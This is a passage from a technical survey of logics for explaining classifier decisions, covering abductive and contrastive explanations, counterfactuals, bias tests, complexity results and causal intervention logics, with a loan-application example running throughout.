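With finitely many features, every decision has at least one abductive explanation. To find one, we can start from the complete description of the case and delete literals until no more can be removed without losing the guarantee of the decision. Lorini (2022), in *Non-Classical Logics for Explanations in AI Systems*, compares this result to Spinoza's principle that everything must have a cause or reason. The result can fail with infinitely many features, because a term must be finite. Suppose a classifier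 returns 1 when every feature is "yes" and 0 when exactly one is "no". No term explains the decision 1, because every term leaves some feature free, and changing that feature to "no" changes the decision to 0. Liu and Lorini show that explanations always exist if some finite set of features determines all the decisions, as male, employed and owner do in the bank example.

### Contrastive explanations

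For contrastive explanations, which answer the question "why not?", the definition in BCL is as follows, with Atm₀ as the set of all features:

CXp(λ, c) = λ ∧ ⟨Atm₀ \ Atm(λ)⟩¬t(c) ∧ ⋀ₚ [(Atm₀ \ Atm(λ)) ∪ {p}]t(c)

The term λ must be true of the case. With every feature outside λ fixed, some setting of λ's features must produce a different decision. If any one of λ's features also keeps its actual value, the decision must remain c, so all of them must change for the decision to change.

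Alice's contrastive explanations are ¬male and ¬owner. Her abductive explanation, ¬male ∧ ¬owner, is not a contrastive explanation because changing either entry alone would get her the loan. The table lists the explanations for both applicants.

| Applicant | Abductive explanations | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | ¬male ∧ ¬owner | ¬male; ¬owner |
| Beth | ¬employed; ¬male ∧ ¬owner | ¬employed ∧ ¬male; ¬employed ∧ ¬owner |

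Either column can be calculated from the other. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the abductive explanations of a decision are the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. A hitting set contains at least one member of every set in a collection, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave some set without one. Hitting both of Alice's contrastive explanations requires her sex and her ownership together, which form her single abductive explanation. Hitting both of Beth's abductive explanations requires employment and either sex or ownership, which gives her two contrastive explanations.

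Fixing a set of features fails to guarantee the decision exactly when changing some of the other features can alter it, that is, when those other features include a whole contrastive explanation. A set of fixed features therefore guarantees the decision if and only if it contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues took this result from the theory of diagnosing faulty systems, where Raymond Reiter had established a similar relationship in the 1980s. It gave them a way to list all the abductive explanations of a decision, which they believed no earlier algorithm could do.

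These definitions remain standard. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026), which concerns a logic for finite sequences of events, names abductive and contrastive explanations as the two main types of formal explanation.

### Counterfactuals and the closest instances

People often state a contrastive explanation as a conditional, such as "If you had owned a property, we would have accepted you." Liu and Lorini define a separate conditional for such statements, φ ⇒ ψ, read "if φ were true, ψ would be true". They base it on the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 account of counterfactuals, which Girard and Triplett (2016) describe in *Ceteris paribus logic in counterfactual reasoning*. In that account, each possible world has an ordering of worlds by their similarity to it. A counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the most similar worlds where its antecedent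 holds.

In BCL the possible worlds are the instances in S, and two instances are more similar the more features they agree on. The closest instances to s at which φ is true are those that differ from s in the fewest features, and φ ⇒ ψ is true at s if ψ is true at all of them. Liu and Lorini show that the operators [X] can express this conditional when there are finitely many features, so it can be defined as an abbreviation in the existing language.

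For Alice, (male ∨ owner) ⇒ t(1) is true. The closest instances at which the antecedent is true are a man who is otherwise like her and a woman with property who is otherwise like her, and the rule accepts both. (Liu and Lorini's Example 4 has ¬male ∨ ¬owner as the antecedent, which must be a slip. That formula is already true of Alice, so the closest instance is her own, and the bank rejected her.)

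Philosophers have long disputed how Lewis's account should measure similarity between worlds. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would launch a nuclear missile at the Soviet Union. Lewis and his critic Kit Fine agreed that if Nixon had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. Fine objected that a world where a tiny miracle stops the missile is much more like ours than a devastated one, so Lewis's theory seems to give the wrong answer. Lewis replied by ranking kinds of similarity. In his ranking, an exact match over a large region of space and time counts for more than approximate resemblance. Girard and Triplett instead add an explicit list of facts that must stay the same, such as the absence of miracles.

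They also quote Lewis on why we can't simply keep everything else the same. If kangaroos had no tails, their tracks in the sand would be different too, or something strange would have to be making the tracks. But on the bank's form, we can change one entry and leave the other three unchanged, as long as S contains the resulting instance. The count then determines which instances are closest.

But counting gives every feature the same weight, so the result depends on how the facts are divided into features. Suppose a bank records race with four yes-or-no features, exactly one of which is "yes". Changing an applicant's race then changes two features, while changing his income from low to high changes one. If either change alone would get him accepted, the closest accepted instance has a high income and his actual race. The conditional "if he had been accepted, he would have had a high income"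 is therefore true, and the explanation leaves out race.

His contrastive explanations do reveal it, because they are minimal in a different sense. No part of a contrastive explanation can be enough by itself, but one explanation can have more literals than another, so the list includes both his income and his race. Liu and Lorini mention that similarity could also be defined by comparing sets of features instead of counting them, which would put the instance with a different race among the closest too.

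BCL allows conditionals that run from the decision back to the form, as this one does. At Beth's instance, t(1) ⇒ employed is true because the applicant is employed in both of the closest accepted instances. The formula is not a claim about an intervention, since overriding the classifier to accept Beth would not give her a job. Lewis's definition, applied to a table of instances, has no built-in direction, unlike the equations of a causal model.

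Liu and Lorini use this freedom for classifiers that sometimes abstain. Suppose the bank's classifier returned ? for Alice and followed the rule for everyone else. Its approximate decision for her would be the decision that all the closest classified instances share. Four instances differ from hers in one entry, and the rule accepts two and rejects two, so the classifier has no approximate decision for her. If it instead abstained only on Beth, it would reject all four of her neighbours, so its approximate decision for her would be rejection.

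### From contrastive explanations to counterfactuals and back

Write λ̄ for the term that reverses every literal in λ. Proposition 7 of Liu and Lorini connects contrastive explanations with counterfactuals:

CXp(λ, c) → (t(c) ∧ (λ̄ ⇒ ¬t(c)))

In words, if a nonempty λ is a contrastive explanation of decision c, then the decision is c and would have been different if all the literals in λ had been reversed. By definition, some instance differs from the actual case in exactly λ's features and gets another decision. Any other instance at which λ̄ is true differs in those features and more, so this one is the closest.

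The converse fails for terms with more than one literal. Liu and Lorini's counterexample has two features, p and q. The classifier returns 0 if both are "yes" and 1 for the other three instances. When both are "yes", reversing both changes the decision to 1, so the counterfactual is true. But p ∧ q is not a contrastive explanation, because reversing either feature alone would have been enough. Alice's case has the same four decisions if p means "not male", q means "not an owner", and her job and address stay fixed. "If you had been a man with property, we would have accepted you" is true, but she would have been accepted with either change alone.

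A contrastive explanation therefore adds necessity to a counterfactual. For a single literal, necessity adds nothing, and the proposition also states that the two are then equivalent. This equivalence holds when S contains the instance with that one feature reversed, as the bank's original model does, but not in all the incomplete models that the paper allows. If the loan is only for people without property, S contains no owners, so there is no closest instance at which owner is true. Under the definition of ⇒, owner ⇒ t(1) is then trivially true of Alice, and so is owner ⇒ t(0). Yet ¬owner is not a contrastive explanation, because no instance in S differs from hers only in ownership.

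Lorini also defines counterfactual explanation separately. A formula φ counterfactually explains decision c if the decision is c and ¬φ ⇒ ¬t(c). Negating and reversing are the same for one literal but differ for longer terms. One of Beth's contrastive explanations is ¬employed ∧ ¬male. Reversing it makes her an employed man, whom the rule accepts. Negating it only requires that she be employed or male. The closest such instances are an employed woman and an unemployed man, neither of whom owns property, and the rule rejects both. This contrastive explanation therefore supports a counterfactual in the sense of Proposition 7 but isn't a counterfactual explanation in Lorini's sense. A bank that gives "if things had been different" reasons needs to specify whether all the listed changes must happen or only some of them.

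### Biased decisions

To express the charge that Alice's sex counted against her, Liu and Lorini divide the features into a set PF of protected ones, such as sex and race, and a set NF of all the rest. A decision is biased if changing protected features alone could alter it:

Bias(c) = t(c) ∧ ⟨NF⟩¬t(c)

In their example, the protected features are male and centre. Four instances share Alice's job and lack of property, and the rule accepts the two men among them. Her rejection is therefore biased.

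According to Proposition 8, a decision is biased if and only if it has a contrastive explanation that contains at least one literal and only protected features. If changing some protected features alters the decision, then some minimal subset of those changes also alters it, and this subset gives a contrastive explanation. The converse follows from the definitions. For Alice, the explanation is ¬male, and male ⇒ t(1) is also true. Her address is protected too, but it isn't part of the explanation because changing it doesn't affect the decision.

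Darwiche and Hirth had earlier given the same definition of a biased decision for classifiers with two outputs. They also gave a test, by which a decision is biased exactly when all its abductive explanations contain a protected feature. Alice's only abductive explanation includes her sex, so the two tests agree. Beth's rejection is unbiased because ¬employed contains no protected feature and guarantees rejection for men as well as women.

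An unbiased decision can still show that a classifier is biased. Darwiche and Hirth call a classifier biased if at least one of its decisions is, and they prove that this happens exactly when some decision has an abductive explanation that contains a protected feature. Beth's other abductive explanation, ¬male ∧ ¬owner, therefore shows that the bank discriminates against somebody, although not against her. The four biased decisions, out of sixteen possible, are those on employed people without property. In two of them the bank rejects a woman, and in the other two it accepts a man, who benefits from the bias.

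Whether a decision counts as biased under this definition depends on which features are listed as protected. Suppose a bank rejects pregnant applicants and accepts everybody else. If sex is the only protected feature, none of the bank's decisions is biased, even though it rejects only women. Reversing the sex of a pregnant applicant yields a pregnant man, whom S excludes, and reversing the sex of anyone else makes no difference to the decision. The bias appears only if pregnancy is also on the list. Somebody therefore has to decide which features to protect before the logic can be used to check whether a decision depends on them.

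### What two layers leave out

Liu and Lorini acknowledge that disputes about correlation and causal chains disappear because their models have only two layers. They say the same of a dispute over whether laws that hold only "other things being equal" are genuine laws of nature.

These disputes do not arise in the model because it cannot represent their subject. Suppose again that Alice would own a property if she lived anywhere but the centre, so that owner = 1 − centre. One can try to represent this in BCL by removing from S the eight instances that violate the equation. Alice's contrastive explanations are then ¬male and centre ∧ ¬owner, since her address and ownership can now change only together. Her abductive explanations are ¬male ∧ ¬owner and ¬male ∧ centre, and the logic gives no reason to prefer either.

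Removing instances captures the correlation between the two features, but not which one determines the other. At Alice's instance in the smaller model, both ¬centre ⇒ owner and owner ⇒ ¬centre are true. In the causal model, moving her out of the centre makes her an owner, but giving her a property doesn't move her out of the centre, because an intervention on owner replaces its equation and doesn't change her address.

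## Proof rules, computing cost and partly known classifiers

Each check on Alice and Beth so far went through the instances of one bank's model. BCL also has a proof system, a list of axioms and inference rules for deriving formulas about classifiers in general. Liu and Lorini prove that the system is sound, meaning that every derivable formula is true at every instance of every classifier model, and complete, meaning that every formula true at all those instances is derivable.

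### The axioms

BCL starts from ordinary propositional logic. It treats [∅], "throughout S", as the necessity operator of S5, a standard modal logic in which "necessarily" means "in every possible case":

- If φ and φ → ψ both hold throughout S, then so does ψ.
- Whatever holds throughout S holds at the actual instance.
- If φ holds throughout S, then "φ holds throughout S" is itself true at every instance.
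- If φ is true at the actual instance, then "φ is true somewhere in S" is true at every instance.
- Whatever is provable holds throughout S.

A reduction axiom then defines every other operator [X] in terms of [∅]:

[X]φ ↔ ⋀_{Y⊆X} (cn(Y, X) → [∅](cn(Y, X) → φ))

The term cn(Y, X) describes one way of filling in the features in X, with "yes" for those in Y and "no" for the others. Exactly one such description fits the actual case, and the axiom requires φ to be true at every instance that fits it.

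Two more axioms give each instance at least one decision and at most one. The last axiom, functionality, requires instances with the same complete description to get the same decision. For Alice's description and the decision 0, it reads:

(d ∧ t(0)) → [∅](d → t(0)), where d = ¬male ∧ employed ∧ ¬owner ∧ centre

These principles can be used to prove claims about Alice without listing any instances. Suppose the bank's rule holds throughout S. Propositional logic gives (¬male ∧ ¬owner) → ¬t(1). The decision must be either 0 or 1, so (¬male ∧ ¬owner) → t(0). The S5 rules extend this implication to all of S. Alice is neither male nor an owner, so the reduction axiom gives [{male, owner}]t(0), the guarantee in her abductive explanation.

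### Infinitely many features

An application form has finitely many entries, but an infinite supply of features lets somebody reason about classifiers without fixing the list of features in advance. It also makes the functionality axiom impossible to write, because a complete description of an instance would be an infinite conjunction and formulas must be finite.

Liu and Lorini therefore drop the axiom and call the result weak BCL. The logic is still complete, although no axiom now requires classifiers to be functions, because any formula that is true in a structure violating this requirement is also true in some genuine classifier. To show this, Liu and Lorini start with a structure in which the formula is true but two copies of the same instance have different decisions. They first shrink it to finitely many points, keeping the formula true. The formula mentions only finitely many features,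 so they can give each point an unmentioned feature of its own, set to "yes" there and "no" everywhere else. No two points now have the same complete description, so the structure represents a genuine classifier, and the formula is still true in it.

For example, suppose the bank accepts one applicant who fits d and rejects another. This contradicts functionality if the form has only four features, but it is consistent if the form has infinitely many, because the two applicants may differ in a feature that d leaves out.

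The finite length of formulas is also the reason why, as in the infinite example described earlier, a decision can lack an abductive explanation. Such cases can't arise when some finite set X determines all the decisions, a condition that BCL can state by requiring the following for each decision c:

[∅]((t(c) → [X]t(c)) ∧ (¬t(c) → [X]¬t(c)))

For the bank, X can be {male, employed, owner}.

### The cost of checking a formula

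A formula is satisfiable if it is true at some instance of some classifier model. For instance, a regulator could write the conditions a loan classifier must meet and check whether any classifier meets them all.

Liu and Lorini show that satisfiability checking for a fixed, finite set of features takes polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the formula's length. Their algorithm evaluates the formula in every classifier model. The number of models doesn't depend on the formula, so it counts as a constant, but it can be very large. Each of the sixteen instances of the bank's form may be missing from S, accepted or rejected, which gives 3¹⁶ = 43,046,721 models. A fifth yes-or-no feature would increase the number to 3³², or about 1.9 quadrillion.

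With infinitely many features, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME contains the problems that a machine able to guess correctly could solve in exponential time. Its complete problems are the hardest of these, and no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them. If formulas may use [∅] but no other [X], the problem becomes NP-complete, like satisfiability in propositional logic. This restriction doesn't reduce what the language can express, because the reduction axiom can eliminate every other [X]. But eliminating them can make formulas far longer, since rewriting a single [X] with twenty features produces 2²⁰ conjuncts, more than a million.

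To explain a real classifier's decision, such as Alice's rejection, we evaluate formulas in one known model. We don't have to search for a model that satisfies them, so these results don't establish how long the explanation takes. Liu and Lorini note that such evaluation takes polynomial time, but the time depends on the size of the model, which lists every instance separately. Thirty yes-or-no features produce over a billion instances. A neural network or a decision tree can represent the same function much more compactly, and the time needed to explain its decisions depends on which representation we have.

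### ExplAIner

*EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much computation this takes for different representations. Its language, ExplAIner, lets users specify the kind of explanation they want as a formula, much like a database query, without needing a separate algorithm for each kind.

The formulas are about partial instances, which are forms with some entries possibly left blank. With the features in the order male, employed, owner, centre, and ⊥ for a blank, Alice is (0, 1, 0, 1) and her abductive explanation is (0, ⊥, 0, ⊥). The language has four basic predicates:

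- y ⊆ x: every entry filled in on y has the same value on x.
- y ⪯ x: y has at most as many entries filled in as x.
- AllPos(y): the classifier accepts every way of completing y.
- AllNeg(y): the classifier rejects every way of completing y.

For a complete form x, a partial form y is sufficient for the decision if the following holds:

y ⊆ x ∧ (AllPos(x) → AllPos(y)) ∧ (AllNeg(x) → AllNeg(y))

An abductive explanation is a y that passes this test but would fail if any of its filled-in entries were blanked out. A *minimum* abductive explanation is a y that passes with the fewest entries filled in. Beth has two abductive explanations, (⊥, 0, ⊥, ⊥) and (0, ⊥, 0, ⊥), but only the first is minimum. The same language can also be used to find the largest number of features an applicant could change without affecting the decision. For Alice, that is all four, since the rule also rejects an unemployed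 man who owns property outside the centre.

An earlier language called FOIL had only ⊆ and a predicate for accepted instances. Arenas and colleagues prove that it can't define minimum abductive explanations, even for decision trees. They consider a classifier with two blocks of features that accepts an instance if every feature in at least one block is "yes". When all the features are "yes", each block is an abductive explanation, and the shorter one is minimum. But for any FOIL formula, there are blocks so large that the formula can't distinguish a block from one that has a single extra feature. ExplAIner can distinguish them because ⪯ compares the number of entries.

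FOIL is also too permissive in another respect. It lets "there is" and "for all" alternate freely, and some of its queries are too hard to answer with a reasonable number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that looks for truth values that satisfy a propositional formula. (This assumes, as most complexity theorists believe, that the relevant complexity classes differ.) ExplAIner prevents this by building queries in three layers:

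- The first contains formulas about ⊆ and ⪯ alone, which don't depend on the classifier.
- The second adds AllPos, AllNeg and claims that some partial form exists. "For all" may range only over forms with a single entry filled in, and n features allow just 2n of these.
- The third combines formulas from the second using "and", "or" and "not".

As a result, each fixed query needs only a fixed number of SAT calls, provided that AllPos and AllNeg take polynomial time to check, as they do for a decision tree. The bank's rule can be written as a tree that tests employment first, then sex, then ownership, and stops as soon as the decision is settled. To check AllNeg(0, ⊥, 0, ⊥), we follow the branches compatible with that form. The two compatible branches, one for unemployed applicants and one for employed women without property, both end in rejection.

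The guarantee also covers some kinds of logical circuit, but not neural networks in general. A network can simulate an arbitrary circuit, and nobody knows how to check in polynomial time whether such a circuit accepts every completion of a form. Even for decision trees, checking whether an explanation is minimum is coNP-hard, so the SAT calls may be slow in the worst case.

Checking a proposed explanation is also different from finding one. To find explanations, Arenas and colleagues define a fragment called Opt-FOIL, which searches for one that meets a condition and is minimal in an ordering the user chooses. This search takes a polynomial number of SAT calls. The contributions they list are theorems like these and include no running times, so they don't establish how quickly ExplAIner would answer queries about models of realistic size.

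### Blank entries and changed rules

ExplAIner uses blanks to express explanations, but applications can also have missing entries. In Liu and Lorini's example, a woman who owns a flat in the city centre forgets to state whether she has a job. They treat the classifier as an observer who sees only a set Obs of features, here male, owner and centre. The formula Kφ, "the observer knows φ", is true if φ holds at every instance that agrees with the actual one on those features.

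The system can establish neither t(1) nor t(0), because the rule accepts the applicant if she is employed and rejects her otherwise. But it can establish that if she is employed, the rule accepts her and employed ∧ owner is an abductive explanation.

Suppose Alice leaves the same entry blank. She owns no property, so the system can reject her without her employment status. It can also identify one abductive explanation, ¬male ∧ ¬owner, which explains the rejection whether or not she has a job. It can't determine whether unemployment is a second explanation, as it is for Beth.

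For a finite set Obs, Kφ has the same truth condition as [Obs]φ. The operator that expresses invariance under changes to the features outside Obs therefore also expresses what an observer knows from the features in Obs. If the visible feature values include an abductive explanation, the observer knows the decision.

Another of Liu and Lorini's extensions changes the classifier. The formula [c := φ]ψ means that ψ holds after the classifier assigns decision c to every instance where φ is true and keeps its other decisions the same. In the two-layer causal model, this changes the equation for the decision, whereas the earlier interventions changed only features.

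If the bank decides to accept everyone with a job, the change is [1 := employed]. An axiom for the new operator makes it easy to work out the effect:

[c := φ]t(c) ↔ (φ ∨ t(c))

Alice is employed, so [1 := employed]t(1) is true and she gets the loan. Her acceptance is also unbiased, because employment alone now determines the decision. Similar axioms remove the operator from any formula, so the extended logic remains complete.

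Liu and Lorini also use assignments to model a simple kind of training. The classifier first returns ? for every instance, and each training case then labels one instance. If the labelled instances closest to an unlabelled one all share a label, the classifier gives it that label too. This is a special case of nearest-neighbour classification, which labels new cases by their similarity to old ones.

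### Precedents and what they leave open

In these examples, somebody knows the classifier's whole rule. A lawyer who consults past cases knows only some of the classifier's decisions and has to work out what they imply for the rest. Liu and colleagues' model of precedent treats a body of case law as consistent when some suitable classifier reproduces it. The model also represents the reasons that judges give.

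A precedent binds courts in more cases when the judge gives a narrower reason for the decision. In the trade secrets case described earlier, two factors favoured the plaintiff, the defendant's deceit and the plaintiff's own security measures. If the judge gives no narrower reason, the precedent shows only that these two factors together outweighed the defendant's. If the judge names deceit alone as the reason, Liu and colleagues translate the precedent as though there had been no security measures. A later plaintiff who took no security measures must then also win if the defendant deceived them and has no favourable factors that the first defendant lacked.

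The judge's reason may not guarantee the outcome by itself, so it need not be an abductive explanation. In this example, deceit guarantees a win only if the product can't be reverse-engineered. A product that could be reverse-engineered would have helped the defendant, but that factor was absent from the original case. Liu and colleagues prove that the stated reason, combined with the absence of all such factors, always guarantees the outcome. They call this combination a *weak* abductive explanation because it might include unnecessary conditions.

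The precedents may also leave a dispute open. In a second case, the defendant had bribed an employee but won because the plaintiff had disclosed the secret. Neither precedent settles a dispute in which the defendant bribed an employee and the product can be reverse-engineered, because some classifiers that fit both precedents favour the plaintiff and others the defendant.

### Explanations of a black box

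Liu and Lorini (2022), in *A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems*, make a set of possible classifiers part of the model. A multi-classifier model consists of a set S of instances and a set Φ of functions, all of which are compatible with what an observer knows. It has two operators:

- □ᵢφ: φ holds at every instance in S, with the function fixed.
- □ᶠφ: φ holds for every function in Φ, with the instance fixed.

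The two operators can be applied in either order with the same result. Further axioms ensure that changing the function never changes a feature, since being uncertain about the bank's rule doesn't make us uncertain about what Alice wrote on her form. Satisfiability checking again takes polynomial time for finitely many features and is in NEXPTIME for infinitely many.

In their example, a conference uses a classifier to accept or reject papers based on four features: significance, originality, clarity and anonymity. An author knows three things about the classifier: it accepts papers that have all four features, it rejects papers that aren't anonymous, and gaining a feature never causes an accepted paper to be rejected. Her own paper is significant, original and anonymous, but unclear.

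Exactly 19 functions fit what she knows, and 14 of them accept her paper. Even after she hears that it was accepted, she can't tell which of the 14 is the real classifier. Two of them are enough to show the difficulty:

| Possible rule | Abductive explanation of the acceptance |
|---|---|
| anonymous, and original or clear | original ∧ anonymous |
| anonymous and significant | significant ∧ anonymous |

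Significance and anonymity don't guarantee acceptance under the first rule, and originality and anonymity don't guarantee it under the second. The longer term significant ∧ original ∧ anonymous guarantees acceptance under both rules, but it isn't minimal under either. So no term is an abductive explanation for every function in Φ, although each accepting function has one. In Liu and Lorini's terms, the acceptance has an objective explanation but no subjective one.

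The reason differs from the one in the infinite case, where no finite term guarantees the decision. Here the author knows that significance, originality and anonymity together guarantee acceptance under all 14 functions, but she doesn't know which part of this set is unnecessary. She still has an explanation if she can accept one that may include unnecessary features.

New information can restore the missing explanation by ruling out functions. Suppose the author learns that the classifier accepts every original, anonymous paper, which leaves six functions. Under five of them, original ∧ anonymous is an abductive explanation. Under the sixth, which accepts all anonymous papers, anonymity is enough by itself. She now knows that one of these two terms explains the acceptance, but not which. If she also learns that the classifier rejects an anonymous paper with no other merits, she can rule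 out the sixth function and conclude that her paper's originality and anonymity explain its acceptance. She still doesn't know the whole rule, because five functions remain.

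## Logics of intervention over causal models

Causal models, unlike BCL, can represent which of two linked features determines the other. Logicians have developed languages for proving claims about interventions in these models. In the version of the loan example where Alice would own a property if she lived anywhere but the centre, the model M keeps the equations of the two-layer model, except that owner = 1 − centre. In Alice's context u, she is an employed woman living in the centre, so owner = 0 and decision = 0.

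### Formulas about interventions

In the language that Halpern (2000) uses in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, a basic formula has the form [Y₁ ← y₁, …, Yₖ ← yₖ]φ, or [Y ← y]φ for short. The part φ combines statements such as owner = 1 using "and", "or" and "not". The truth condition is:

(M, u) ⊨ [Y ← y]φ if and only if (M_{Y←y}, u) ⊨ φ

Here M_{Y←y} is the model M with the equation for each variable in Y replaced by a constant. Three formulas are true of Alice:

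- [centre ← 0](owner = 1 ∧ decision = 1). Moving her out of the centre makes her an owner, which gets her the loan.
- [owner ← 1](centre = 1 ∧ decision = 1). Giving her a property gets her the loan and leaves her address as it was.
- [centre ← 0, owner ← 0](decision = 0). Moving her while preventing the change in ownership achieves nothing.

An acyclic model has exactly one solution in each context under any intervention, so for any φ, either [Y ← y]φ or [Y ← y]¬φ is true. BCL's operator [X] lacks this property because it ranges over many instances. For example, [{male}]t(0) and [{male}]¬t(0) are both false of Alice in the original model, since the rule accepts some women and rejects others.

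The first and third formulas show that a further change can reverse the result of an intervention. Ordinary conditionals behave the same way. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) quotes an example from Lewis's *Counterfactuals* (1973) in which the party would have been lively if Otto had come, but dreary if both Otto and Anna had come.

### The axioms

Galles and Pearl introduced three of the axioms in the table, and Halpern added recursiveness. X may stand for several variables or none.

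| Axiom | Statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | If [X ← x](W = w) and [X ← x](Y = y), then [X ← x, W ← w](Y = y) | Moving Alice makes her an owner and gets her the loan, so moving her and also setting owner to 1 gets her the loan |
| Effectiveness | [X ← x, W ← w](W = w) | After we set centre to 0, centre is 0 |
| Reversibility | If [X ← x, W ← w](Y = y) and [X ← x, Y ← y](W = w), then [X ← x](Y = y) | Setting owner to 0 leaves centre at 1, and setting centre to 1 leaves owner at 0, so centre is already 1 |
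| Recursiveness | If X₀ affects X₁, X₁ affects X₂, and so on up to Xₖ, then Xₖ does not affect X₀ | Address affects ownership and ownership affects the decision, so the decision does not affect address |

According to the composition axiom, adding a setting to an intervention doesn't change its effects if that setting would have come about anyway. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (2019) points out that logicians who study default reasoning call the same principle "cautious monotonicity". In the recursiveness axiom, "X affects Y" means that changing X changes Y in some context and with some setting of other variables.

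*An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (Galles and Pearl, 1998) proved a completeness theorem for acyclic models. Halpern explains that this theorem takes the causal order of the variables as given, an assumption he removed by adding the axiom of recursiveness. Composition, effectiveness and recursiveness, together with propositional logic and the requirement that each variable has exactly one value after an intervention, are enough to derive every formula that is valid in acyclic models. Recursiveness has to cover more than pairs of variables, because a model can contain a loop even when no two variables affect each other. In one of Halpern's examples, three variables form a loop in which each affects only the next.

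Reversibility follows from the other axioms in acyclic models. Halpern needs it as an axiom for a wider class, in which models may contain loops but every intervention still leaves exactly one solution. For example, suppose X = Y and Y = −X, where each variable can be −1, 0 or 1. The only solution is X = Y = 0, and setting either variable determines the other. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) shows that reversibility also holds in acyclic models whose laws permit several outcomes, so it does not require solutions to be unique.

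Checking whether some acyclic model satisfies a formula is NP-complete if the list of variables is part of the input. As with BCL, the problem becomes easy when the list is fixed and finite.

### Interventions and closest worlds

An intervention keeps the context and all the equations except those it replaces. Lewis's account of counterfactuals keeps whatever makes a world most similar to the actual one, but leaves open what similarity consists in. Pearl saw this difference as an advantage of causal models. In a passage quoted in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, he says that counterfactuals in these models rest directly on the mechanisms that produce the worlds.

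In the BCL model without the eight impossible instances, ¬centre ⇒ owner and owner ⇒ ¬centre are both true of Alice. If both described interventions, reversibility would imply that she already owns a property, which she doesn't. So no causal model with unique solutions can make both true of her.

Lewis's framework can avoid this result if we keep the worlds that break an equation. Suppose that the closest world in which Alice owns a property is one in which she owns a flat in the centre, contrary to owner = 1 − centre. Then "if she had owned a property, she would still have lived in the centre" is true, as it is in the causal model. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, give three conditions under which an ordering of worlds matches a whole acyclic model:

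- Every assignment of values to the variables occurs at some world.
- If the antecedent fixes all the variables but one, then in the closest worlds the last variable has the value that its equation gives it.
- The exogenous variables keep their values in the closest worlds unless the antecedent changes them.

Every formula of the intervention language then has the same truth value in both kinds of model. The theorem comes from an earlier paper, *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (Halpern, 2011), which examined Galles and Pearl's claim that acyclic causal models add no restrictions to Lewis's framework. Halpern concluded that the claim is correct if one considers only orderings that match an acyclic model, but that their argument for it is incorrect. Galles and Pearl had set aside Lewis's axioms for antecedents containing "or" because the intervention language cannot express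 "if she had been a man or an owner". But the proof of a formula without "or" may need an axiom that contains "or".

Their argument would also apply to models that have loops but unique solutions, and for those the conclusion is false. Suppose three lamps stand in a circle, and each is on exactly when the lamp before it is on and the lamp after it is off. Without intervention, all three are off. Switching on any one lamp turns on the next and leaves the one before it off.

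No ordering of worlds can reproduce these three results. A closest world with lamp 1 on also has lamp 2 on. Lamp 1 is off in all the closest worlds with lamp 2 on, so this world isn't one of them, and some other world with lamp 2 on is closer. By the same reasoning, some world with lamp 3 on is closer still, and some world with lamp 1 on is closer than that. This contradicts the assumption that the first world was a closest one with lamp 1 on.

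### Causal rules as propositional formulas

Specifying a causal model in full takes a lot of space. With n endogenous and m exogenous yes-or-no variables, a table of all the equations has n × 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ⁻¹ entries, which is over 10 billion for 20 endogenous and 10 exogenous variables. Lorini (2023), in *A Rule-Based Modal View of Causal Reasoning*, stores the causal information as propositional formulas instead. A state is a pair (C, V), where C is a set of formulas, the causal base, and V is the set of atoms that are true. V must satisfy every formula in C. Alice's state is:

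- C = {owner ↔ ¬centre, accept ↔ (employed ∧ (male ∨ owner))}
- V = {employed, centre}

The formula □φ, "it is causally necessary that φ", is true at a state if φ is true at every state with the same causal base. For a propositional φ, this means that φ follows logically from the causal base.

The two rules in C are equational, meaning that each has the form p ↔ ω and that no atom has more than one rule. For bases of this kind, an intervention is a replacement. To make Alice an owner, we remove owner ↔ ¬centre and add owner ↔ ⊤, where ⊤ is a formula that is always true. The formula [owner = 1]ω is true if ω holds at every state with the new base. It doesn't keep Alice's context fixed, so we have to state her circumstances explicitly:

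[owner = 1]((¬male ∧ employed ∧ centre) → accept)

Lorini applies the method to five people with opinions about nuclear energy. Cath is in favour exactly if Ann and Bob both are. Mary is in favour unless Cath is in favour and Ted is against. Bob agrees with Mary. Bob must therefore be in favour, because if he were against, Cath would be against too, so Mary would be in favour, and Bob with her. But if an intervention makes Cath support nuclear energy whatever Ann and Bob think, Bob will be against if Ted is.

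Lorini also defines a Lewisian conditional on these states. One state is at least as close to the actual state as another if it keeps all the actual rules that the other keeps, and possibly more. Only rules count towards closeness, not facts. The conditional then gives different answers to two questions about Alice:

- If owner were true, would she live outside the centre? Yes. A state can make owner true and keep both rules, and owner ↔ ¬centre then puts her outside the centre.
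- If the rule owner ↔ ⊤ were in the base, would she live outside the centre? Not necessarily. This rule displaces owner ↔ ¬centre, and nothing else in the base determines her address.

The first conditional involves reasoning backwards from ownership to its cause, which philosophers call backtracking. The second behaves like an intervention, and Lorini proves that this correspondence holds in general for equational states. If at least one solution remains after an intervention E, then [E]ω is true exactly when "if E's rules were in the base, ω would be true" is true. In this sense, interventionist conditionals are a special case of Lewisian conditionals in which the antecedents are about rules.

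The condition about solutions always holds in acyclic models but can fail in models with loops. Suppose we make Ann support nuclear energy and Ted oppose it. Bob must then be in favour, so Cath is too, so Mary is against it, and therefore Bob must also be against it. The rules now have no solution, so [E]ω is true for every ω, even a contradiction. We instead evaluate the Lewisian conditional at states that drop one of the three original rules, where no contradiction is true.

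### Adding and removing rules

De Lima and Lorini (2024), in *Model Checking Causality*, allow any change to the causal base, not only replacements that set a variable. The operation +X adds a set X of formulas to the base, and −X removes it. A sequence π of such operations turns C into a new base, Cπ. The formula □_π φ means that φ is causally necessary after the operations in π:

(S, U) ⊨ □_π φ if and only if (S′, U) ⊨ φ for every S′ = (C′, V′) ∈ U such that C′ = Cπ

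U is the set of states under consideration. If π is empty, □_π is the ordinary □, an S5 operator like "throughout S" in BCL.

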